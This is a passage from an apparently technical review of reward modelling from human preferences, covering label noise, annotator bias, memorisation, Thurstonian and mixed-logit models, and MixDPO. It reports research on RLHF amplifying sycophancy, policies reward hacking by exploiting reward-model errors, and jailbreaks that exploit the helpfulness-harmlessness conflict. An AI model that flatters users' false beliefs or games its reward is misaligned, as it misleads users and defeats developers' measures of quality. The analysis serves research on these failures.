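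Even when trained on purely random labels, the model still ranked answers partly by length, with a rank correlation of 0.39. Random swaps remove any preference for length from the labels, so this ordering probably came from the pretrained network. The network's existing tendencies have more influence when labels are weak.

The original labels also contain errors, so total noise can exceed these percentages. Wu puts the existing noise at 10% to 15%, because Anthropic's researchers agreed with the annotators about 63% of the time. That estimate looks low, because if two people with the same taste err independently and agree 63% of the time, each must err about 24% of the time. The three-day retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* implied an error rate of about 20%. If 20% of labels are already wrong, swapping 10% of all labels brings the total to 26%.

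### Random errors and reversed close calls

Noise does less harm if it falls mostly on close pairs and goes in both directions. Aouad and colleagues tested this in the experiments behind their √log M law, where M is the number of comparisons. A 70-billion-parameter gold reward model labelled 300,000 pairs, either always choosing the answer it scored higher or choosing at random with Bradley-Terry probabilities. The random choices reversed 33.6% of the labels. The gain still followed the law, with a slightly looser fit (R² fell from 0.99 to 0.95 for the smallest reward model).

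Wu got a very different result by swapping every pair in the 30% with the smallest reward gaps. This nearly destroyed the signal in both reward models, while swapping the 30% with the largest gaps left it largely intact. Wu considers this a warning because annotators are least reliable on close pairs.

Wu's procedure reversed every close pair, whereas annotators who waver on a close pair sometimes choose A and sometimes B. The reversal is a consistent error, so more data of the same kind would only reinforce it. The contrast with Aouad and colleagues' experiment suggests that the direction of the errors matters more than their number, though the experiments differ in too many ways for a strict comparison.

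Consistent errors occur in practice. Wu mentions a scoring bug in UltraFeedback; correcting it changed the preferred answer in nearly half of all examples. The bug went unnoticed for months, until somebody inspected the data by hand. Accuracy on held-out pairs from the same dataset could not have revealed it, because the bug affected those pairs too.

### Leanings that annotators share

Annotators can also make the same mistake without a bug. Suppose a user states a false belief, and annotators prefer an answer that agrees with it over one that corrects it 55% of the time. Collecting more labels would measure this preference more precisely but not remove it. As with the earlier 55% preference, training with a KL weight β of 0.1 multiplies the odds by 7.4, so a model that agreed 20% of the time before training would agree 65% of the time afterward.

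Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this happens in general. Sycophancy here means endorsing a user's false belief. Let m₁ be the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's agreeing answers, and m₀ the same average over its correcting answers. Then

odds of agreeing after training = odds before × m₁/m₀

Optimising harder, by weakening the KL penalty, does not always make a shared leaning worse. When the penalty is strong, only the average rewards matter, and training increases sycophancy if agreeing answers have the higher average, but when it is weak, the few answers with the highest rewards have the most influence. Suppose every agreeing answer has a reward of 1, while 5% of correcting answers have a reward of 2 and the rest 0. With a penalty strength of β = 1, training doubles the odds of agreeing. At β = 0.1, it cuts them about 1,100-fold,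 because the policy moves to the correcting answers with a reward of 2.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement by taking factual questions and adding a wrong belief, such as a hint that the user thinks the answer is X. For each prompt they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers and scored them with public reward models. Agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. Picking the highest-scoring of n samples made sycophancy more common on those prompts as n grew, and rarer on the others. A model was also more sycophantic overall after reinforcement learning than before it.

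The experiment shows that a tilted reward changes behaviour in the expected direction. It doesn't show that annotators caused the tilt, because the researchers did not vary the labels. They suspect that annotators who write their own prompts, as PRISM's participants do, reward agreement more than outsiders would, because they may hold the mistaken belief themselves. Collecting labels for the same prompts from both their writers and other people would test this.

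Cyclic choices can make fitted rewards favour correcting the user even when the average log-odds favour agreeing. In a constructed example by Shapira and colleagues, answers a and b agree with the user and c and d correct the user. Annotators choose b over d 98% of the time, d over c 94% and c over b 64%, which forms a cycle. The average log-odds between agreeing and correcting answers favour agreement by 0.32, but the best-fitting Bradley-Terry rewards favour correction by 0.07. A developer who looked only at the choices between agreeing and correcting answers would therefore predict the wrong change in behaviour. The example involves no training run, but it shows how cycles can change what a policy learns.

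Shapira and colleagues also derive a correction that keeps sycophancy at its original level while changing the policy as little as possible. It subtracts β log(m₁/m₀) from the reward of agreeing answers whenever this amount is positive. The correction requires a reliable detector of agreement, and the model could learn during training to agree in ways the detector misses.

AI judges also have shared leanings. On MultiPref pairs where annotators disagreed and one answer complied with a request while the other refused, the judge tested by Zhang and colleagues preferred the complying answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* suggests another possible source of shared leanings among human raters.

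This 2026 audit framework is based on the hypothesis that annotation conditions may systematically change an annotator's state, and with it the labels. If the same conditions affect many annotators in the same way, their errors will not cancel out. No training experiment yet supports this hypothesis.

### Why averaging stops helping

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, study the average score of several AI judges or reward models. If each of J evaluators has errors with variance σ², and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, the error of the average has variance

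σ² · [1 + (J − 1)ρ] / J

Four evaluators with independent errors cut the variance to a quarter of a single evaluator's. In one audit, four real evaluators were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones, which implies a correlation of about 0.56 between their errors. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of evaluators would be equivalent to only 1.8 independent ones.

Agreement among the evaluators does not show that they are right. If all of them overrate long answers by the same amount, their scores look exactly as they would if long answers were better. Afrin and Shihab prove that scores alone can't distinguish the two cases, so a developer needs some outside measure of quality.

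They tested whether averaging helps in practice on maths problems, which have checkable answers. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each problem, and the evaluators picked one. Picking by the average score of five evaluators gave a correct answer on 10% of 120 test problems, about three percentage points more than single evaluators achieved on average, though about 37% of the problems had a correct answer among the 32. More elaborate ways of combining the scores did not clearly beat the plain average.

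The formula also applies to human annotators. Collecting five labels per pair reduces the effect of misclicks and changes of mind, but if all five annotators prefer confident answers, the reward model will score those answers higher.

### What reward models memorise

A reward model can also learn the habits of particular annotators. The usual test is to hold out all the data from some annotators and check whether the model does worse on it. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (2019), by Geva, Goldberg and Berant, examined this problem in language-understanding datasets, where one crowdworker may write many of the examples.

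The closest recent equivalent for preference data is *What do Reward Models Memorize?* by Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026). They trained a reward model based on Llama 3.2 1B on each of 25 subsets of PRISM, and did the same with a larger dataset called Community. Each pair was in 20 of the subsets and absent from five, and all of a user's pairs were included or excluded together. A pair's memorisation score is the average probability that the 20 models trained on it assign to the chosen answer, minus the average for the other five. If these averages are 90% and 50%, the score is 40 percentage points.

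The strongest predictor in PRISM, where the answers come from 21 language models, was which model wrote each answer. The reward models learned to recognise the style of popular models and had to memorise the cases in which a user preferred an unpopular one. They also predicted that longer and more compliant answers would win. Pairs in which the user chose a refusal or a very short answer, sometimes a single word, tended to have high memorisation scores.

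In Community, reward models did much worse on unseen users with at most a secondary education. Nearly all of these users came from a second wave of recruitment, and they did not differ from other users in English proficiency or choice of topics. Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that the reward models memorise this group's traits.

Noise could produce the same pattern. If a group's labels are more random, a model can fit them only by memorising them, and it will do worse on new labels from that group. The design also can't separate memorising annotators from memorising pairs, because held-out pairs always come from held-out annotators. A cleaner test would compare new pairs from annotators in the training data with new pairs from annotators outside it, so that any difference would come from the annotators.

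Verhoeven and colleagues also found that models fitted training pairs better when the user's preference was strong, but did not predict new pairs of this kind much better. They call this a misallocation and argue that an ideal reward model would instead memorise difficult, controversial pairs. That seems wrong for pairs with one label each, because the label on a close or controversial pair depends heavily on chance and on who gave it. Memorising such labels is the failure developers want to avoid. In PRISM, the strength of preference was also part of the training loss, which may explain some of the pattern.

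Their most relevant result for heterogeneity concerns political topics. In PRISM, opinionated answers on controversial subjects were typical of pairs that the reward models predicted only moderately well, whether or not the models had trained on those pairs. This pattern would be expected if users with different views gave contradictory labels on similar prompts, but the researchers found associations and did not test causes.

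Commercial developers have encountered memorisation too. *Command A* (2025), Cohere's technical report on its language model, describes a "catastrophic collapse" in reward-model performance on a second pass over the same data, whereas in Gao and colleagues' experiments four passes were merely no better than one. Cohere's developers made a single pass over about four million lower-quality pairs, followed by about 350,000 better ones. They set the target probability at 50% for reliable ties and 99.9% for the most reliable pairs, which limits the target reward gap to 6.9 and avoids saturation.

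### Over-optimisation and the missing experiment

Gao and colleagues' curves from 2022 are still the reference point for over-optimisation. For best-of-n sampling, they model the gain as d(α − βd), where d is the distance from the starting policy. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how α and β depend on the amount of data.

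Aouad and colleagues propose that the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons relevant to a prompt, so ten times as much data justifies about 2.3 more units of KL divergence. A smaller budget wastes some of the data, and a larger one risks over-optimisation. In their theory, noisy labels don't change this rule, but they reduce the guaranteed gain.

Picking the best of n answers corresponds to a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 3.2 for the 64 samples in Wu's experiment and 8.0 for the 8,192 in Aouad and colleagues' experiment. Wu's test therefore covers fairly mild optimisation and can't show what happens when training pushes a policy much further. Aouad and colleagues leave policy training and human preferences to future work.

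None of these papers varies only heterogeneity or only cycles and then measures the final policy. Wu varies random errors, Zhang and colleagues study only the reward model, and Shapira and colleagues compare prompts rather than groups of annotators. The earlier simulation by Shirali and colleagues, with three types of annotators, comes closer, but it measured accuracy on test pairs rather than the quality of a policy's answers.

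Varying heterogeneity alone is difficult because, if a different annotator labels each pair, two opposed camps look the same in the data as noisy annotators with the same pooled choice rates. Swapping one for the other therefore changes neither the reward model nor the policy, apart from chance. It does change how well the policy serves each camp, so the researchers would have to score the policy's answers separately for each group. They could also keep the number of labels fixed and vary the number of annotators, to see how much one person's tastes shape the policy when that person supplies hundreds of labels.

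To test the effect of cycles, researchers could simulate two populations of annotators whose preferences are equally strong on average, one with a consistent ranking and one with cycles. They would train a policy on each population's labels at several KL budgets and measure how often that population prefers the policy's answers to the reference model's. If the noise, the sampled pairs and the number of labels are the same for both, and the rate peaks at a lower KL budget or falls further in the population with cycles, then the cycles are responsible.

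## Thurstonian models and rewards with a variance

A Bradley-Terry reward gives each answer a score but doesn't measure how much judgments of that answer vary. Thurstonian models, which are older, include both a score and a variance. Letting some judgments vary more than others could remove part of the misspecification bias, and developers could use a reward model that also predicts the variation to identify answers that divide annotators.

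### Thurstone's law

In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, proposed that each item a person judges produces an impression that changes from one occasion to the next. A handwriting specimen may look excellent today and merely good tomorrow. Thurstone took the impressions of item i to be normally distributed with mean μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ, and assumed that the person picks whichever item makes the better impression at that moment. The difference between the two impressions is then normal too, so

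P(i beats j) = Φ((μᵢ − μⱼ) / sᵢⱼ), where sᵢⱼ² = σᵢ² + σⱼ² − 2ρᵢⱼσᵢσⱼ

Φ is the standard normal distribution function, and ρᵢⱼ is the correlation between the two impressions. A judge in a generous mood thinks better of both specimens, which makes the correlation positive and the choice more consistent. Contrast has the opposite effect, because a good specimen can make the one beside it look worse.

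If every pair has its own correlation, the model always has more unknowns than there are choice rates to fit. Thurstone therefore set out five cases. Case I describes one person who judges every pair many times, with the same correlation for all pairs. Case II applies the formula to a group whose members judge each pair once. Case III assumes the correlation is zero, Case IV also assumes the standard deviations are similar, and Case V assumes they are equal.

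In Case V, sᵢⱼ is the same for every pair, so it only sets the unit of measurement and the formula simplifies to Φ(μᵢ − μⱼ). Cattelan (2012) explains in *Models for Paired Comparison Data* that Case V differs from Bradley-Terry only in using a normal curve instead of a logistic one. After rescaling, the two curves never differ by more than one percentage point. If A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, Bradley-Terry predicts that A beats C 77.8% of the time and Case V predicts 78.2%.

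Bradley-Terry and Case V differ only at the extremes. If A beats B 95% of the time and B beats C 95% of the time, C beats A about once in 360 comparisons under Bradley-Terry and once in 2,000 under Case V. Case V therefore penalises a misclick on a very easy pair more heavily. In both models, an item that wins all its comparisons gets an infinite score, so Case V doesn't prevent saturation either. Case V also satisfies strong stochastic transitivity, so it fails on much the same data as Bradley-Terry.

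### What unequal variances add

Thurstone's full law is more flexible. Suppose A is a two-sentence answer about the wine stain, B is the same answer with a spelling mistake, and C is a full page. Opinions of A and B rise and fall together, so the difference between those opinions hardly varies.

| Pair | Difference in means | Standard deviation of the difference | Choice rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.5 | 0.25 | 98% |
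| B over C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 84% |
| A over C | 1.0 | 0.7 | 92% |

Bradley-Terry and Case V both satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, which requires A to beat C at least 98% of the time, so neither can fit these rates. A Bradley-Terry model trained only on the first two pairs would predict 99.6% for the third. It would also score A 3.8 above B and B only 1.7 above C, although the mean differences are equal. Annotators agree about the spelling mistake because it is easy to see, and Bradley-Terry treats that consistency as a strong preference.

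Conversely, unequal differences can produce equal choice rates. In Thurstone's example from *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, judges prefer specimen B to A 71% of the time, and C to B just as often. But impressions of B vary 1.5 times as much as those of A, and those of C 1.5 times as much as those of B. The distance from B to C is therefore 1.5 times the distance from A to B, whereas Case V would make them equal.

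Correlated utilities also help the model handle near-copies. When annotators split evenly between A and C and a copy of C is added as a third option, a model with independent utilities of equal variance predicts that they will choose A a third of the time. Raising the correlation between C and its copy to 0.8 increases A's predicted share to 43%, and a correlation of 1 returns it to the original half.

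### Why normal utilities cannot produce a majority cycle

The difference between the jointly normal utilities of A and B is also normal, whatever their variances and correlation, so it is symmetric around μ_A − μ_B. It is positive more than half the time exactly when μ_A is larger than μ_B. The model therefore cannot represent majorities that prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, because that would require μ_A > μ_B > μ_C > μ_A.

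The model also rules out some patterns that aren't cycles. Let a be the mean difference between A and B, and b the one between B and C, with neither negative. The standard deviation of a sum is never larger than the sum of the standard deviations, so

(a + b) / s_AC ≥ (a + b) / (s_AB + s_BC) ≥ the smaller of a / s_AB and b / s_BC

The rate at which A beats C must therefore be at least as high as the lower of the rates at which A beats B and B beats C, a condition called moderate stochastic transitivity. If A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, a Thurstonian model can fit a rate of 65% for A over C, but not 55%. Some of the excess violations that Chawla, Thompson and Young found in AI judges may be like the 55% case.

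The proof also applies to differences between people. If everyone's utilities come from one normal distribution, Condorcet's three groups can't exist, and the best fit to their balanced labels is three equal means. When moving from one judge to many, Thurstone called normality safe only if the group "is not split in some curious way".

The normality assumption also makes the mean and the majority agree. In the earlier two-group example, the majority liked an answer whose mean utility was negative. A Thurstonian model fitted to the 52.6% choice rate would give the answer a positive mean, as Bradley-Terry did. Adding a variance doesn't help, because the error comes from the shape of the distribution.

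### Utilities that depend on the comparison

One person's answers can also form a cycle. *Identification and Small Sample Estimation of Thurstone's Unrestricted Model* (Maydeu-Olivares and Hernández, 2007) points out that this can't happen if the person's utilities stay fixed while they judge every pair. Takane (1987) added an independent random error to each pair, which allows cycles but treats them as chance.

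Tsai and Böckenholt (2006), in *Modelling intransitive preferences*, instead let an option's utility depend on what it is up against. The utility of option j when compared with k is

u(j against k) = μⱼ + ε(j against k)

and the ε terms for the same option may be correlated across comparisons. In Tversky's gambles, people may look at payoffs when two gambles are close and at probabilities when they are far apart. A person who thinks unusually well of a gamble in one kind of comparison may then think less of it in the other, which the model represents as a negative correlation.

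They tested this by repeating Tversky's experiment with four lotteries. Lottery a paid $20 with a probability of 7/24, and each of b, c and d paid a dollar less with a probability 1/24 higher. Böckenholt (2006), in *Thurstonian-Based Analyses*, gives the results for one participant:

| Quantity | Observed | Model with stable utilities | Model with correlated pair effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| a chosen over b | 61% | 50% | 63% |
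| b chosen over c | 52% | 45% | 50% |
| a chosen over c | 47% | 46% | 44% |
| Cyclic patterns among a, b and c | 33% | 24% | 31% |
| Cyclic patterns among b, c and d | 31% | 24% | 31% |

The correlated model fits the cyclic patterns much better. Böckenholt says it also accounts for the violations of weak stochastic transitivity, but the equation above can't do that alone. If the pair effects are normal and average zero, the option with the higher mean still wins more than half the time. The fitted rates of 63%, 50% and 44% would then require a's mean to be higher than b's, b's to equal c's, and c's to be higher than a's, which is impossible. The fit must therefore have used more than this equation, perhaps the general version of the model, in which an option's mean can also depend on the option it is paired with. That version can represent any majority cycle, but if every pair has its own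 means, it no longer ranks the options.

These models need the same person to judge all the pairs, preferably several times, and preference datasets almost never contain such data. Tsai and Böckenholt (2008), in *On the importance of distinguishing between within- and between-subject effects*, developed a version that uses data from many judges to estimate both lasting tastes and temporary variation, and applied it to choices between earlier and later rewards.

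With four options, the model already has twelve pair effects, two for each of the six pairs, and Cattelan found no results on which restrictions would make it identifiable. For the lotteries, the researchers could reduce the pair effects to a single correlation parameter because Tversky's theory predicted which comparisons should go together. Nobody has such a theory for essays, so a developer with one label per pair couldn't distinguish pair effects from ordinary noise.

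### Reward models that predict a spread

Reward models can estimate means and variances for answers that nobody has labelled repeatedly, because they learn from similar answers to other prompts. Siththaranjan and colleagues call this approach distributional preference learning, in which the model outputs a distribution of utilities for each answer instead of one number. In one version, the distribution is normal, and the probability that annotators prefer answer A to answer B follows Thurstone's formula with zero correlation, as in Case III.

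They motivate the method with hidden context, their term for anything that affects a label but isn't in the reward model's input, such as the annotator's identity, passing moods and instructions. In HH-RLHF, some annotators chose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one, and developers usually pool the two sets of labels. An answer that explains how to pick a lock is preferred under the first instruction and rejected under the second, so it should get a wide reward distribution.

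Some jailbreaks, prompts designed to get harmful answers from a model, exploit this conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. When Siththaranjan and colleagues marked down answers whose rewards had a wide spread, the reward model preferred jailbroken answers much less often. But the dataset already records which instruction each annotator followed, so a developer could train a separate reward for each instruction instead of inferring the conflict from a variance.

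Zhang and colleagues tested whether a predicted spread can identify pairs on which real annotators disagree. Their model also outputs a mean and a variance, but it learns from every annotator's label, including ties and the strength of each preference. A reward difference below 0.5 counts as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant preference. During training, Zhang and colleagues also assume that two answers are more strongly correlated when more annotators call them tied.

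In the table, accuracy is the share of individual labels that the model predicts correctly. AUROC is the chance that the model ranks a strongly divided pair as more divisive than a pair that is not strongly divided, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
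| Bradley-Terry, all labels | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Mean and variance, wins and losses only | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Mean and variance, graded labels | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Distribution over scores from 1 to 5 | Not tested | Not tested | 65.9% | 0.648 |

The model in the third row uses the loss from Siththaranjan and colleagues and is barely more accurate than chance on MultiPref. The graded version is as accurate as Bradley-Terry and raises AUROC by 0.16 on MultiPref and 0.10 on HelpSteer2. On HelpSteer2, predicting the whole distribution of scores raises AUROC more, by about 0.16, but it requires annotators to score each answer separately.

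The gain on MultiPref is less impressive than it looks. For the Bradley-Terry models, Zhang and colleagues took a small reward gap as the sign of a divided pair. Using a large gap instead would have raised the score from 0.438 to 0.562. The same reversal would have given 0.600 for Nemotron, a public 70-billion-parameter reward model they also tested, close to the 0.615 from the predicted variance. Nobody would have known in advance to reverse the rule, but the comparison suggests that the variance adds only a little information about disagreement.

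An AUROC of 0.615 is also too low for reliable filtering. About 11% of MultiPref pairs are strongly divided. If the model's scores are roughly normal, flagging the most suspicious tenth of pairs would catch fewer than a fifth of the divided ones, and about four in five flagged pairs would be false alarms.

A predicted spread may be more useful for choosing what to check by hand. Zhang and colleagues used the model in the last row to rank the prompts in WildBench, a benchmark in which an AI judge scores answers to real user requests. Among the 50 prompts the model ranked most divisive, they found 21 where some models complied and others refused, and eight with ambiguous requests. The judge preferred the complying answer in all 21 cases. They did not check a random sample of prompts, so we don't know how much the ranking helped.

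*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a newer method that gives each answer a probability for every rating on a fixed scale. The chance that A beats B is the chance that a rating drawn for A is higher than one drawn for B. Unlike a normal distribution, the distribution over ratings can have two peaks, for example when half the annotators love an answer and half hate it.

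The method's 32-billion-parameter version averaged 68.5% on three benchmarks, compared with 64.3% for a 27-billion-parameter Bradley-Terry model. But the Bradley-Terry model scored higher on the human-preference benchmark, 68.3% to 63.9%. The two started from different language models, so neither result isolates the effect of predicting a distribution. Accuracy also doesn't show whether the predicted spread matches real disagreement.

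### What the variance measures

A wide reward distribution can mean that annotators have different tastes, that each annotator is inconsistent, or that the reward model was trained on too few similar answers to estimate the reward precisely. Thurstone's law uses the same formula for one person's changing impressions and for differences within a group. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* presents the spread as a measure of both the model's uncertainty and annotator disagreement, but more labels would reduce only the model's uncertainty.

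The choice rate for one pair can't identify the variance. If annotators choose A over B 69% of the time, the difference in reward could have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1, or a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2. In Case III, Thurstone needed at least four items and the choice rates for all six pairs, but most preference datasets have only two answers per prompt.

A neural network can overcome this by pooling similar answers. Suppose a divisive answer has a standard deviation of 3 and its rivals have a standard deviation of 1. The divisive answer beats a rival whose mean is one unit lower 62% of the time and one whose mean is one unit higher 38% of the time. If its standard deviation were also 1, the rates would be 76% and 24%. So when answers of some type, such as blunt opinions on abortion, win close to 50% of the time against both weak and strong rivals, a reward model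 can learn that they have a high variance. However, answers that are merely hard to judge also win close to 50% of the time, and we can distinguish the two only by repeating questions.

Even complete choice rates don't determine the variances of individual answers, because choices depend only on the differences between answers. Cattelan gives an example with three items. In one version, the items are independent and each has a variance of 1. In the other, their variances are 0.75, 1.5 and 1.25, with covariances of 0.125 between the first and second and 0.375 between the second and third. The difference between any two items has a variance of 2 in both versions, so the choice rates are identical, even though the second item has the same variance as the first in one version and twice the variance in the other. A reward model's estimate that one answer is more divisive than another therefore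 depends on an assumption about correlations, usually that there are none.

Sparse labels can also make these models overconfident. The loss in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* never increases when the chosen answer's probability moves to a higher rating or the rejected answer's to a lower one. If each answer appears in one pair with one label, the best fit gives the chosen answer the top rating and the rejected answer the bottom one, both with certainty. The fixed scale keeps the rewards finite, but the model still becomes certain from a single vote. Normal distributions have the same problem, because shrinking both variances towards zero pushes the predicted probability of the observed choice towards one. A small variance can therefore reflect either agreement between annotators or a shortage of labels.

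### Whether penalising variance limits over-optimisation

A cautious developer might replace the reward μ with μ − λσ, where λ sets the size of the penalty. This makes sense if σ measures the likely error in the reward model's estimate. Suppose 100 answers are equally good, but the reward model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 on 50 familiar answers and 2 on 50 unfamiliar ones. The largest of 50 normal errors averages about 2.25 standard deviations, so the best-scoring familiar answer will score about 1.1 units too high, and the best-scoring unfamiliar one about 4.5. Without the penalty, the policy will usually pick an unfamiliar answer because of its error.

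Setting λ to 2.25 would remove this advantage on average. With 1,000 answers of each kind, the largest error averages 3.24 standard deviations, so the same penalty would be too small. A developer therefore needs a larger penalty when the policy optimises harder.

The argument depends on σ being larger for unfamiliar answers, which may not be true when the variance is learned from annotators' disagreements. That variance reflects how people judged the training answers, so a five-page reply to a question about wine stains may get a low variance because it resembles long replies that annotators liked. Disagreement among separately trained reward models is a more direct sign that an answer is unfamiliar, but it doesn't reveal errors that all the models share.

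*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) describes a method that gives less weight to a reward when several value estimates disagree or when annotators' ratings vary. In grid games and simulated robot-control tasks, the method reduced reward hacking, where a policy exploits errors in its reward, by up to 93.6%. It also kept safety violations close to zero with 10% to 30% noise in the ratings.

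These results provide little evidence about preference-trained language models. The three annotators were simulated, and they gave numerical ratings, so their disagreement could be measured directly, which is impossible for a pair with only one label. Singha also assumes that larger reward errors come with more uncertainty, so the method does not protect against an error that everyone makes confidently.

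If σ measures differences in taste, a penalty on it can do harm. Suppose that when the college assistant mentions Pell Grants, utility falls by 0.1 for 80% of users and rises by 3 for the other 20%. The mean gain is 0.52 and the standard deviation is 1.24. With λ = 0.5, the score falls to −0.10, so the assistant leaves the information out. In the jailbreak test, the same kind of penalty was useful because dissenting labels could be warnings about harm. The variance is the same whether a minority strongly benefits from an answer or strongly objects to it, so a developer has to find out which is the case before choosing a penalty.

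## Mixed logit and mixture models of annotators

A reward with a variance can show that annotators differ about an answer, but not who prefers what. Mixed logit models describe a population in which people have different tastes. In the textbook *Discrete Choice Methods with Simulation*, Train traces their first use to two studies of car demand in 1980. Several groups have recently adapted them to preference training. These models could remove the misspecification bias from pooling different tastes, but fitting them can also produce annotator types that don't exist.

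### Averaging over tastes

Suppose again that an annotator's reward for an answer is θ·x, where x lists the answer's features and θ the person's tastes. The standard logit formula gives the chance that the person picks answer i from a set:

L(i; θ) = exp(θ·xᵢ) / Σ exp(θ·xⱼ)

A mixed logit averages this over the distribution f of tastes in the population:

P(i) = ∫ L(i; θ) f(θ) dθ

If f is normal, some people can like a feature that others dislike. A log-normal distribution gives the coefficient the same sign for everyone, which suits features such as price, where everyone prefers to pay less but some care more than others. In a latent-class logit, there are instead K types of people with shares w₁ to w_K, and the integral becomes a weighted sum of K logits.

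When one person makes several choices, the model multiplies that person's choice probabilities before averaging over tastes. This lets it separate lasting tastes from noise, so economists and marketing researchers usually ask each respondent to make a series of choices.

The integral seldom has a closed form, so researchers often estimate it by simulation. They draw many values of θ from f, average the resulting probabilities and adjust f until the recorded choices are as likely as possible. For latent classes, they can use expectation-maximisation (EM), which alternates between calculating how likely each person is to belong to each type and refitting each type to everyone's choices, weighted by those probabilities. Hierarchical Bayes estimates the population's tastes and each person's tastes together. A person's estimate is close to the population average when they have two recorded choices,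 but depends mostly on their own choices when they have fifty.

### What the approximation theorem covers

McFadden and Train (2000), in *Mixed MNL Models for Discrete Response*, proved that under mild conditions a mixed logit can approximate the choice probabilities of any random-utility model as closely as desired. It can therefore reproduce the similarity effect. Suppose half the annotators strongly prefer the short answer about the wine stain and half strongly prefer the full page. Adding a copy of the full page splits only the second group's choices, so the short answer keeps 50% and each full page gets 25%. The population violates independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) even though each group satisfies it.

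However, a mixed logit is a random-utility model, so it can't produce an attraction effect that breaks regularity. For example, it can't predict that adding an inferior copy of the full page will raise the full page's share from 50% to 60%.

Mixtures also cannot reproduce strong cycles. If annotators choose A over B 70% of the time and B over C 70% of the time, the triangle inequality requires a mixture to predict that they choose A over C at least 40% of the time. In a 70% cycle, they do so only 30% of the time. The highest rate a mixture can give all three pairs in a cycle is two thirds, as in Condorcet's three groups.

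*A Separability Foundation for Random Coefficients Logit* (2023) explains that the theorem also needs a rich class of utilities, such as high-degree polynomials, which makes the model hard to identify and estimate. Most applied work uses linear utilities instead.

In the earlier example of the compromise effect, adding a five-page answer lowered the short answer's share from 50% to 35% and the full page's from 50% to 45%. If utility is linear in length, the people most drawn to five pages also tend to prefer the full page to the short answer, so the full page must lose at least as much as the short answer. A mixture with more flexible utilities can fit the shares, but only by including people who like five pages best and still prefer the short answer to the full page. Such people probably don't exist, so the model would be treating a context effect as an unusual taste.

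### When tastes produce cycles

Whether a mixture allows majority cycles depends on the shape of the taste distribution. Aouad and colleagues prove that if tastes are symmetric about their mean, the majority always prefers the answer with the higher mean utility. Let t be the mean utility of A minus that of B, and e one annotator's deviation from this difference. The share of annotators who choose A is the average of σ(t + e). If t is zero, the share is 50%, because symmetry makes e and −e equally common and σ(e) + σ(−e) = 1. The share rises with t, so most choose A exactly when its mean utility is higher.

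Mean utilities can't form a cycle, so under this condition majorities can't either. A mixed logit with normally distributed tastes meets the condition, so it can't produce majority cycles, and neither can a Thurstonian model.

The symmetry has to hold for the differences in utility between answers. For general utilities, Aouad and colleagues state it for each answer separately, which is not enough. Suppose each of Condorcet's three groups has utilities of 3, 2 and 1 for its first, second and third choices. Every answer then has utilities of 1, 2 and 3 across the groups, so each distribution is symmetric and all three means are equal. Yet A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each about 53% of the time. For linear rewards, Aouad and colleagues require symmetry of the whole list of tastes, which rules out this cycle.

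Even two types of annotator can produce a cycle if the groups differ in size. Suppose 60% of annotators mildly prefer longer answers about the wine stain, with a utility gap of 1.2 between the short answer and the paragraph, and the same gap between the paragraph and the full page. The other 40% strongly prefer shorter answers, with gaps of 5. Then the short answer beats the paragraph 54% of the time, the paragraph beats the full page 54% of the time, and the full page beats the short answer 55% of the time. The majority often choose inconsistently between answers of similar length, so the more consistent minority wins those comparisons, and the majority wins only when the difference in length is large.

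### Random strength, shared direction

Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, apply the idea of random tastes to direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO's loss is −log σ(βh), where β is fixed and h is the policy's shift towards the chosen answer. MixDPO draws β from a log-normal or gamma distribution and learns the distribution during training:

−log E[σ(βh)]

Both distributions allow only positive values, so everyone in the model prefers the same answer and people differ only in how consistently they choose it. The predicted choice rate is still an increasing function of a single reward gap. MixDPO therefore satisfies strong stochastic transitivity and can't represent two opposed camps or a cycle. Imai and colleagues acknowledge that they model how strongly people respond to a shared idea of quality, not disagreement over what quality is.

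MixDPO doesn't prevent saturation either, because with a single label the loss keeps falling as h grows. Under plain gradient descent and a gamma distribution with the starting shape of 2, h eventually grows as the fourth root of the number of steps, faster than the logarithmic growth under DPO.

Imai and colleagues tested the method on PRISM, HH-RLHF, and the English part of the multilingual dataset Community Alignment. GPT-4 Turbo compared each trained model's answers with those of the same model before preference training. The table gives the win rates for Pythia 2.8B.

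| Method | PRISM | Community Alignment | HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 51.1% | 35.9% | 69.3% |
| MixDPO, log-normal | 59.6% | 41.2% | 71.7% |
| MixDPO, gamma | 62.3% | 47.6% | 58.2% |

The gamma version gained 11 points on PRISM but lost 11 on HH-RLHF. With Llama 3.2 1B, it gained only 3 points on PRISM and lost 17 on HH-RLHF.

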